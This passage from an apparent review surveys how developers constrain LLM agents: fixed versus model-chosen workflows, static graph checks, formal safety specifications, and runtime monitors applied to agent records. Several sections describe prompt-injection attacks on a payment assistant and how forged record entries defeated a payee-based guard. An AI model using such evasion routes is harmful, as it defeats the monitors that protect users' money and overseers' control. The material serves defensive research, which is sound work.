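Guards limit an agent's actions but mostly leave the model to choose the order of its steps. A developer could instead write that order into the program. For the electrician's invoice, the program would search the inbox, have the model read the amount, look up the account number in the address book, ask the user to confirm, and pay. Reading one document would be the model's only task. Such an agent is much easier to check, but it works only if the developer can foresee the steps. Researchers disagree about how often that is possible, and about how much a fixed order limits an agent when it isn't.

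### Loops written in code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that most agents give the model work that programming languages already do perfectly. Suppose an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If the model chooses what to do after every page, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or start the report too early. A short loop visits all eight pages every time and calls the model only to write the summaries:

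```
summaries = []
for url in urls:
    summaries.append(summarise(fetch(url)))
```

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it could still make one during a long task. Letting code control the order of steps also keeps prompts short, whereas a model that runs its own loop has to reread the history of the task to work out where it is. In Qi and colleagues' design, each call gets the full text of the calls that led to it and only a summary of the calls that have finished.

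The program can still leave some decisions to the model. It can prompt the model to choose the next stage from several options, then branch on the answer. For an open-ended job, such as looking for security holes, the model can choose each action inside a loop whose stopping condition and maximum length are set in code.

Qi and colleagues tested such an agent on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps, it completed 93.5% of the web-browser tasks, 80.0% of the multi-application tasks and 100% of the operating-system tasks. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% with a limit of 100 steps. The leaderboard entry used different software, so other design differences could explain part of the gain.

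Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, builds the division between exact and uncertain work into a language called SPL. `GENERATE` calls a model, and `EVALUATE` can let a model judge which branch to take. `SOLVE` sends a calculation to mathematical software, and `ASSERT` lets the workflow continue normally only if a condition holds. In simplified form:

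```
GENERATE formula(@question) INTO @f
SOLVE @slope SYMPY := "diff({@f}, x)"
GENERATE explanation(@slope) INTO @answer
```

The model turns a question into a formula, the algebra library SymPy differentiates the formula exactly, and the model explains the result. SymPy differentiates whatever formula the model writes, even if it is the wrong one for the question.

Gong ran ten models on 20 mathematics problems, three times each with the software and three times without. Depending on the model, 32% to 93% of runs passed with the software and 77% to 100% without it. These figures aren't comparable, because without the software any non-empty answer counted as a pass. With it, a run passed if every calculation ran without error, even if the model had chosen the wrong calculations. The experiment mainly measures how often models produce work in a form the software accepts. A common failure was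 an expression the software couldn't evaluate, such as one that used `^` instead of `**` for a power.

### Letting the model write the loop

A model in charge doesn't have to choose every step separately. It can write the loop over eight pages itself, and the computer will run that loop just as exactly as one from a developer. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, takes this idea furthest. O'Connor removes the scaffolding's control over what happens next. The model's reply is itself a program, which determines whether to call the model again and with what text:

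$$\text{self-call}(p) = \text{eval}(\text{complete}(p))$$

Here `complete` has the model continue the text $p$, and `eval` runs the result as a program. If that program contains another self-call, the process repeats; otherwise, the agent stops. For the eight pages, the model could write a loop that gives each page to a fresh copy of itself and passes only the summaries to its own next call.

O'Connor proved that from this starting point, a single reply can set up any computable way of running an agent with the same model, including a fixed pipeline if the model predicts that one would work best. A developer could also write any program that the model could, so the only disagreement is over whether the developer or the model should choose the program. Developers now put a lot of effort into designing scaffolding, and O'Connor suggests that models trained for the job might eventually design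 it better, as learned methods have overtaken hand-designed ones before.

The theorem shows what a model could write, but current models do less. The models O'Connor tested had to learn a new language, SPELL, from their prompt. In one exercise, GPT-5.4 had to write a program that passed a sentence through a series of copies of itself, each of which rephrased it. The model succeeded in 4 of 8 attempts. On ordinary tasks, it mostly worked one call at a time, though it often grouped several tool calls together and dropped old results from its context.

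With GPT-5.4 at high effort, the SPELL agent solved 40 of 80 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI solved 43 with the same model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, SPELL solved 171 of 300 and Codex CLI solved 185. At medium effort, SPELL used about 7 million tokens (fragments of text) on Terminal-Bench, while Codex CLI used 51 million. But on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, SPELL completed 42.1% of tasks and Codex CLI completed 63.2%. Both agents let the model choose its actions, though to different degrees, so these results don't cover workflows that a developer has fixed.

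The best argument for putting the model in charge is that nobody can list the steps of some tasks beforehand. An engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault chooses each test after seeing the result of the last. Qi and colleagues accept that such exploratory work may need a model in control. Routine work has surprises too. The electrician might write that this invoice replaces an earlier one, or ask to be paid in two parts, and a program with no branch for either case will stop or pay the wrong amount. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues described earlier, a central program that strictly followed its protocol met every objective far less often than agents that could adapt when a tool failed.

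### Translating COBOL

Most comparisons between the two approaches change several things at once. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two versions of an agent that differ only in how execution is controlled. The task was to translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on. Both versions had the same models, prompts, settings, and tools for editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The fixed version always applied, validated and tested the model's code in the same order, with retries under set rules. In the other version, the model chose which tools to use, in what order, how to repair errors and when to stop.

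The programs came from a standard test suite for COBOL compilers, with 382 programs and known correct results. Accuracy is the average share of tests on which a translation produced the same output as the original. The success rate is the share of runs in which the translation ran without errors and passed every test. Lwin and Kumar repeated the runs to see how bad the worst ones were:

| Model | Control | Accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy at the 5th percentile of runs | Average accuracy of the worst tenth |
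|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

Fixed control was slightly more accurate with every model, but model control succeeded more often. A successful run passes every test, so accuracy is lost only in unsuccessful runs, and those failed a larger share of their tests under model control. With Claude, 9.8% of runs under fixed control were unsuccessful. They lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, so they failed about 35% of their tests on average. Under model control, only 8.2% of runs were unsuccessful, but they failed about 44% of their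 tests. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, unsuccessful runs failed 34% of their tests under fixed control and 57% under model control.

A company that discards any translation with a failed test would therefore prefer model control, while one whose programmers repair the failures might prefer fixed control. But the differences in accuracy are tiny, and Lwin and Kumar don't state how many times they repeated each run. The difference in cost is much clearer, since model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost about $40 under fixed control and more than $140 under model control.

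This task suits fixed control unusually well, because the steps are known in advance and test results determine whether the program tries again. The experiment is good evidence that a model wastes effort when it has to rediscover a known procedure, but it can't show what happens when nobody knows the procedure. Even on this task, more of the translations were fully correct when the model controlled the steps.

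The test suite also has limits. The COBOL originals passed 8,886 tests, while the translations passed 9,006 under fixed control and 8,986 under model control. All 274 of the originals' failures were in one module, and a perfectly faithful translation would have failed those tests too. The tests also check only the finished program, so an agent could have run a harmful command while producing a correct translation without affecting the scores.

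### Planning trips and diagnosing crashes

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, have an expert write the whole procedure as a program, which calls the model only at set points. They tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a user's requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. Their program removes restaurants already in the plan before the model picks the next one, so the model can't repeat one. They compared it with ReAct, the standard loop in which a model chooses each action after seeing the last result, and with Google's ATLAS, in which several specialised agents cooperate. All three used Claude Sonnet 4:

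| System | Plans that met every common-sense rule | Plans that met every user requirement | Plans that met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| ATLAS | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Blueprint | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The blueprint did best on the rules written into its code, and slightly worse than ATLAS on the user's requirements. To test whether the blueprint's advantage came only from the expert giving it more knowledge of the rules, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. On a score for constraints met, ReAct got 17.0, ATLAS 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2. This supports their view that code applies a rule every time, while a model can fail to apply one in its prompt.

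But the published numbers are inconsistent. If 54.4% of 1,000 plans met every common-sense rule, at least 455 plans broke at least one, yet Qiu and colleagues count only 11 violations. The exact pass rate of 35.56% equals 64 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set. An average over three runs of 1,000 tasks would be 35.53% or 35.57%, so the systems may not have been tested on the same tasks. ReAct's results in the main test would give about 62 under the formula for the 100-task score, but its reported score is 17. The travel results deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

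The blueprint also did better than ReAct in two smaller comparisons. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it completed 97.0% of tasks and ReAct completed 91.0%. On 30 simulated science experiments, it completed 17 and ReAct completed 13. Both failed on experiments in plant growth and genetics, which require discoveries that can't be written into a fixed procedure in advance.

Qiu and colleagues also describe a blueprint used daily to diagnose servers that run out of memory. One diagnostic step makes a server pause, so the program does not run it until the server has stopped handling customers' requests. Before this check was added, engineers recorded about six incidents a quarter in which the step ran on a busy server. Afterwards they recorded none. The time to a reviewed draft report fell from about 30 minutes to 5. However, the check only guards one step, and it would work just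 as well with an agent that chose its own steps.

Writing blueprints takes some work, but perhaps less than one might expect. The server program has 332 lines. People wrote 53 workflows with an agent's help, and more than 90% of them passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion. Some of the others had contradictory business rules, which the company had to resolve before anyone could write the program.

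### Checking a workflow before it runs

A fixed workflow is a graph, with steps as points and possible moves between them as arrows, so software can examine every path through it in advance. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from programs written in four common agent frameworks. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still get replies, so testers may not notice that ordinary ones never do. Agentproof finds the dead end without running the agent.

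It can also check that nothing sensitive happens without a person's approval. For the payment assistant, the graph might be:

```
search inbox -> read amount -> look up account -> ask user -> pay
```

Agentproof deletes every human step and checks whether any path still leads from the start to `pay`. Here none does, so every payment needs approval. If a developer had added a shortcut for small invoices from `look up account` straight to `pay`, Agentproof would find that path and print it, even if no test had ever included a small invoice.

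To check rules about order, Agentproof turns each rule into a state machine, like the one for authentication described earlier, and explores every reachable combination of a workflow step and a machine state. A graph with 12 steps and a machine with two states have at most 24 combinations. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph with 5,000 steps, while the 18 workflows in the main test had 5 to 12 steps each. Agentproof found all the known defects in those workflows, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows and included the defects themselves, so the result doesn't show how common such defects are.

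The results also depend on what the graph and the rules contain. In one framework, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. One rule for software releases requires approval to follow a release, so a team that releases first and approves later would satisfy it. The graph also omits what the model writes at each step.

Most of this advantage disappears when the model chooses the steps. The graph then has arrows from the model to every tool and back, including one straight to `pay`. Agentproof could only report that the agent might pay without asking, which is true of any such agent. Some frameworks also let a running agent add steps, and Xavier and colleagues warn that earlier results may no longer hold unless the tool checks the new graph. Developers of such agents have to rely on guards at run time.

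Many commercial systems combine fixed control flow with choices made by the model. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a language that PayPal uses for tasks such as product search. PayPal reports that development takes 60% less time than with ordinary code. The workflow calls some functions at fixed points, and at other points the model selects from a list of tools. The compiler checks the fixed part for unreachable steps, undefined variables and circular dependencies, but it can't determine which tool the model will select.

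### Whether stronger models close the gap

If models could write complete and correct workflows in advance, fixed control flow would hinder the work little. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how close models are to doing this, using 650 office procedures that involve services such as Slack and Salesforce. In one condition, the model wrote a whole workflow before seeing any particular case, and the workflow then ran without further model calls. In the other, the model chose each action after seeing the last result. The score averages how closely the tool calls matched a reference run and whether the agent made the right changes and no others.

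| Model | Workflow written in advance | Step by step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 22.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 12.9% | 54.5% | 41.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2% | 62.2% | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning | 59.9% | 68.4% | 8.5 |

The gap is closing for the strongest models, but not steadily. It grew slightly between two generations of GLM, and larger models in the same family didn't consistently have smaller gaps. Working step by step remained more accurate than advance workflows for every model, but it used about 23 times as many model calls and generated 3.6 times as much text, averaged over three models. The best model's advance workflows produced both the right changes and the right final output in only 32.3% of cases.

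These results look worse for fixed control than the COBOL study's, but people designed the COBOL pipeline, and the model kept working inside it. In AgentOrch, the model had to design the workflow and then couldn't help while it ran. Much of the difficulty lay in small details, such as specifying exactly where an earlier result will contain the customer's number that a later step needs. A model working step by step can read the result and find the number. Showing the model the actual inputs beforehand made almost no difference on average.

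Stronger models are also better at coordinating their own work. In O'Connor's exercises, GPT-5.4 wrote valid programs for coordinating parallel copies of itself in 9 of 24 attempts, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 22. Better models therefore reduce the disadvantages of setting a workflow in advance, but they also make fewer of the errors that led developers to want one.

### Plans that a program checks first

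A middle course is to let the model write a plan, check the plan, and then run it as fixed code. CaMeL and the systems that type-check a model's programs already work roughly like this. Qi and colleagues object that a model-written plan is still a product of chance, and that the computer will run a wrong plan exactly as written. This objection holds for mistakes that the check can't detect, but it can detect many others.

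Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing them run, and all eight models improved, by 6.2 percentage points on average. In three models examined more closely, over 90% of the gain came from repairing workflows that were invalid from the start. A checker could have found all of those faults before the workflows ran, and its error messages alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Building the workflow piece by piece, with a check after each, raised scores by 10.0 points on average across six models, although one model got worse. Training on 3,000 example workflows raised scores by 12.2 points across five models.

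*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found a similar benefit from building workflows in pieces, using 29 tasks from IT departments. The share of workflows with a valid structure ranged from 31.5% to 82.8% across models when they wrote each workflow all at once, and from 74.1% to 97.8% when they built it in pieces. A valid structure means that the file has the right format and displays correctly, so some of these workflows may still do the wrong thing.

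Plans can also come from past runs. *FlowScout* (2026) describes a system that searches records of successfully completed tasks for the most common pattern of tool calls, then adds model calls where the task requires them. This approach suits a company's everyday jobs better than new ones.

For the payment assistant, a checker would confirm that every path to a payment passes through the user's approval and that the account number comes from the address book. If the model writes the plan before reading any email, as in CaMeL, text hidden in the invoice can change the amount but can't add a step.

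A fixed plan can fail when something unexpected happens, for example when the electrician isn't in the address book. The program can then stop and request a new plan from the model, which the checker must also examine. But by then the model may have read the invoice, so an attacker could have influenced the new plan in ways that the first one ruled out. An agent that writes a new plan after every surprise works much like one that chooses each step as it goes, and its safety again depends mainly on the checker's rules.

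## Whether rules can capture what people want

A program that checks plans or actions can only apply the rules somebody gave it. Some sceptics think the whole approach fails because nobody can write the most serious harms as conditions for a program to check. They see this, rather than the lack of an exact semantics, as the main obstacle to safe agents.

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong compares two rules for a program. A programmer can prove that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that rule mentions only the program's own behaviour. To state precisely that the program must not break anything else on the internet, the programmer would have to describe every way in which every other system might fail. Some database server, for example, may have an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. A program that never contacts any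 other system would satisfy the second rule but be useless.

The payment guard's rule, which allows at most one payment for each approval, is like the rule about the motors, while "Never act against the user's interests" is like the one about the internet.

### Guaranteed safety and its critics

The commenter was responding to a debate about a proposal for much more ambitious proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Each system would come with a proof that it is safe, or a proved limit on the probability of harm. Such a proof needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then uses the world model to check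 whether the system meets the specification.

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples in the last column apply its levels to a payment assistant:

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assistant has no rules |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Testers try the assistant and decide whether it seems safe |
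| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | A second model decides whether each payment is reasonable |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | At most one payment for each approval |
| 4 | Formal rules with some terms that trained models interpret | No payment for a forged invoice, with a classifier to detect forgeries |
| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that AI writes and people check | AI drafts hundreds of rules from a bank's policy, and staff check each one |
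| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of financial harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation | Nobody has an example |

Most of the guards described earlier are at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

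A measurable substitute for what people want can help, but it may stop working once a system starts to optimise against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a company that wants to prevent large purchases might limit each payment to £500. An agent with a £900 bill could then pay it in two parts, without intending to cheat.

The paper gives two partial answers. The first is to write the rule for the whole system instead of its hardest component. A self-driving car's designers can define a collision even if they can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Similarly, the rule "no money leaves without the user's approval" can be written without defining a genuine invoice. The second is to write a stricter rule than necessary, as guards do when they protect secrets. Both answers replace a vague rule with one that a program can check, but they also block some legitimate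 work.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that this approach can handle the threats that matter most. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

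Misinformation is harder still, because a chatbot's designers can't know whether its reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they would not know whose mind to model. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposal makes. For instance, Dickson argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the much narrower goal of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Martinez Suñe adds that a specification can allow for a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require proving that failures never happen.

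The world model doesn't have to be exact either. Nora Ammann, who runs a research programme based on these ideas, defends them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model might contain only the claim that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true and useful even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. One reader asked how anyone could find such a limit for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. This is a good objection, because an engineer who is unsure about a temperature can allow a wider margin, but manipulation has no agreed scale on which to set one.

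Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. Omohundro focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys, and argues that engineers can design such systems so that these properties can be proved, and that AI would soon make the proofs easy to produce. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can't replace other work on AI safety.

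Omohundro was right that proofs would become much easier to produce, as the verification of 123 software libraries has since shown. But Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, and doubted only that it would soon help much with world models and specifications.

The proposal's supporters have also changed their plans. ARIA, a British research agency, funds Ammann's programme, which originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. It moved £18 million away from training AI models for this work because ARIA expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025).

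Ammann also writes that as proofs scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The two sides therefore agree more than they did in 2024 about where the difficulty lies, but they still disagree about how many of the important harms a narrow rule can prevent.

### From words to a formula

Even when a program could check a rule, somebody has to turn what people want into a formula. In their review of research on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck. They searched six databases for work from 2022 to 2026 and included 38 studies.

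They also used GRADE, a scale from medical research, to rate the evidence for the field's nine main claims. They rated it Moderate for two claims and Very Low for seven. A Very Low rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Most of those seven claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The two Moderate claims are that language models produce grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark.

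One person chose the review's 38 studies. When three of the authors later repeated the search to check these choices, they found only 13 of the 38, plus ten relevant studies that the original search should have found. The ratings are a reasonable warning about individual numbers, but the list of studies is incomplete.

The review's main figure on translation comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model turns a description of a task into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best model trained specifically for the task got 34.2% right.

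A valid translation can still be wrong. Suppose the task is to stack five blocks in one tower, but the goal the model writes includes only four. A planning program can solve this problem, and a verifier can prove that the solution reaches the stated goal, but the fifth block stays on the table.

These figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, because GPT-4o is two years old and the claim is one of the seven with a Very Low rating. Evidence about newer models is less direct. In one study in the review, GPT-5 scored 96.3% at judging whether plans met their requirements, but nobody checked whether the formal models it wrote in the process were faithful to the plans. OpenAI's o1 did much better at writing AgentSpec rules, but that test was much easier. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% for translating requirements in open-ended settings.

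Better models will make fewer mistakes, but translation has no equivalent of the proof checker that lets a model keep trying until a proof is right. No program can reject a formula because the user meant something else. Suppose the user tells the payment assistant, "Ask me before you pay anyone new." Here are two reasonable translations:

$$\forall x\ G\big((pay(x) \land new(x)) \rightarrow O\,ask(x)\big)$$

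$$\forall x\ G\big((pay(x) \land new(x)) \rightarrow O\,agree(x)\big)$$

The first formula requires the assistant to have asked about the person before paying them, while the second requires the user to have agreed. The first is closer to the user's words, but the second is probably closer to what the user meant. If the assistant asks, the user refuses, and the assistant pays anyway, the assistant satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

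Software can find a trace like this one automatically and ask the user whether the assistant behaved acceptably. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. Some of the translation systems in the review also ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. Asking about examples is promising because most people can judge an example more easily than a formula. But comparing candidates only reveals where they differ. Both formulas above would let one agreement cover every later payment to the same person, so software that compares them would never ask the user whether that is acceptable.

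### Rules with terms in ordinary language

Another approach is to leave part of the rule in ordinary language. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, describe a system for checking a language model's answers against rules that experts write. They use the example of a law that forbids chewing gum on Singapore's railways. An expert writes:

```
InRailway(x) => not ChewGum(x)
```

The expert then writes a one-sentence definition of each term, or *predicate*. `ChewGum(x)` means that "a person x consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum", and `InRailway(x)` means that the person is in some part of the railway premises.

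Suppose the text describes a man called Alex who chews gum on a crowded train, until the train jolts and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. A component called the perception agent reads the text and decides which predicates hold:

| Person | `InRailway` | `ChewGum` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | True | True | The rule is broken |
| The stranger | True | Unknown | The text doesn't settle it |

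Ordinary logic computes the result from these values, and the same values always give the same result. The perception agent has to use judgement earlier, when it fills in the table. It must decide whether nicotine gum counts, whether unwrapping a piece is an attempt to consume it, and whether a shop inside the station is part of the premises. If it gets one of these wrong, the logic will produce a wrong answer. Such a rule is at level 4 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking.

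RvLLM can also use a rule to find contradictions. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. The rule is that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves their order, so RvLLM can multiply by 10 and deduce from the model's answer that 151.2 is greater than 152. It can then prompt the model to compare those two numbers. If the model answers that 151.2 is not greater, at least one of its two answers must be wrong. This method found nearly all the errors in 100 comparisons of this kind, but it would miss an error if the model made the same mistake both times.

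Adding RvLLM to various models looking for violations of the railway law raised the share of violations caught by between 15.7% and 50.2%. In a test on algebraic inequalities, for which the rules were incomplete, RvLLM found 52.2% of the wrong solutions.

Rules help by splitting one large judgement into several small ones. "Is this person chewing gum?" is easier to answer than "Is this behaviour lawful?", and a company can measure how often the software answers it correctly. A guard could refuse whenever the answer is "unknown", as LeanGuard does when data is missing, but it would then block legitimate actions when the text left out a detail the rule needed.

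### Finding the rules that nobody asked for

Both approaches start from a rule that somebody has already thought of. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find rules that nobody has thought of yet, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes it as a source of rules for agents. The analyst asks people which losses they can't accept, rather than which rules they want, and works backwards to the actions that could cause those losses.

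A common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, considers four ways in which any action could contribute to a loss. For the payment assistant's power to send money, the analysis might look like this:

| How the action could go wrong | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The electrician's invoice becomes overdue | Warn the user three days before the due date |
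| It happens when it shouldn't | The assistant pays an account number from a stranger's email | Take account numbers only from the address book |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before the user has agreed | Require approval before every payment |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | Give every repeated payment an end date |

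A user asked to list rules would probably mention the second and third. Few would think of the fourth until not having it cost them money. The first row is useful because people writing rules for guards tend to think only about actions to forbid.

The method makes omissions less likely but can't rule them out, because it depends on the analyst's list of losses and knowledge of the system. Some hazards it finds will also have no checkable rule. For example, an analyst studying a medical assistant will identify bad advice as a hazard, and will then face the problem Dalrymple and colleagues described.

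### From a formula to the record

A guard reads only a record of tool calls and messages, so something has to determine which entries count as an approval, a payment or another event. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing records support this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed agent runs that other researchers had recorded and checked them with MonPoly, an established program for monitoring temporal rules. Because the runs were replayed, the results can't show how an agent would have reacted to being stopped.

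The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They applied the rules to AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one, and R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

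| Recorded runs | Runs that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o's runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

With false alarms on 29.3% of ordinary runs, the rules would be unusable as an automatic guard. At these rates, if 10 in 10,000 runs contained a successful attack, the rules would flag 7 of the attacks and about 2,900 ordinary runs.

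Kekatos and colleagues found no errors in the logic when they checked the STAC runs with three other programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four programs flagged the same 347 runs. But the records contain almost no approvals, so a list of suspicious words would have given the same results. AgentDojo has none in 6,899 runs, which turns the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" into "no payment".

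This supports the sceptics' claim that semantics was not the obstacle. The obstacle here is that AgentDojo's user sends only one message and so can't approve the agent's actions, which is easier to fix than the problem the sceptics describe. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks to the agent throughout, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. Those runs include no attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the same rules would catch. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be a much fairer test.

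Matching entries to events caused errors too. The researchers classified tools by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer", and for words that suggest an approval, including "ack", short for "acknowledge". Some tools for the messaging service Slack have those letters in their names, so the software counted their use as approval. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of AgentDojo attacks caught from 61.6% to 70.1%, without any change to the formulas.

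The R-Judge results bear more directly on the sceptics' main point. Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge involve leaked private information, false statements or bad advice, where the harm depends on what the text means. The rules flagged fewer than a quarter of these records, and they flagged safe records almost as often. More complete records wouldn't help much, because a rule about the order of actions can't distinguish good advice from bad.

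### People the user has paid before

More specific rules can reduce false alarms when the record contains the information they need. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an honest run and an attack can consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the honest run, the account number belongs to a supplier in the transaction history, but in the attack it appears only in the text of an email.

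Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general payment rule with one about the payee:

$$\forall p\ G\,(transfer(p) \rightarrow O\,known(p))$$

The agent may transfer money to $p$ only if $p$ has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. With GPT-4o, this gave the following results in the banking tasks:

| Payment rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
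|---|---|---|
| Needs an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Needs a known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

There were only 25 ordinary runs, so the second column is imprecise. But across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary runs and added none. The rule uses "known" as a substitute for "someone the user wants to pay", so it still blocks some legitimate payments to people the user hasn't paid before. Like the NOMOS guard, it also misses attacks that send money to someone the user has paid before.

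An attacker can also falsify the record. Text placed where the agent will read it may make a stranger look like a known payee. The attack can work even if the model isn't fooled, because the guard relies on the false entry. In the researchers' tests, it defeated the simple version of the rule in most of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged.

A stricter version counts a payee as known only if a lookup the agent actually made returned the payee's details. It resisted every attempt in the test and flagged the same attacks and ordinary runs as before. It wouldn't protect against an attacker who controlled the lookup tool. The two versions behave identically until somebody tampers with the record, so a test without an attacker would show no advantage to the stricter one.

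### What the record would have to contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software should record twelve fields for every event. For the electrician's payment, they might look like this:

| Fields | Example | What a rule could use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session | 14:05 on 3 March, session 81 | Reject an approval that has expired or belongs to another session |
| Actor, tool, action | The assistant, the bank's payment tool, "transfer" | Identify payments without guessing from a tool's name |
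| Object, recipient | Invoice 1047, the electrician's account | Prevent a second payment for the same invoice |
| Source, trust domain | The address book, trusted | Reject an account number from a stranger's email |
| Approval number | Approval 12 | Match the payment to what the user approved |
| State before, state after | Balance of £900, then £660 | Confirm that the right amount left the account |

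The three collections of attacks record the tools and actions, and often the object or recipient, but none records real times, approval numbers, or the state before and after each action. The researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate rules with time limits. In one, MonPoly allowed an agent to export data 12 hours after the user consented, but reported a violation when the same export happened at 48 hours.

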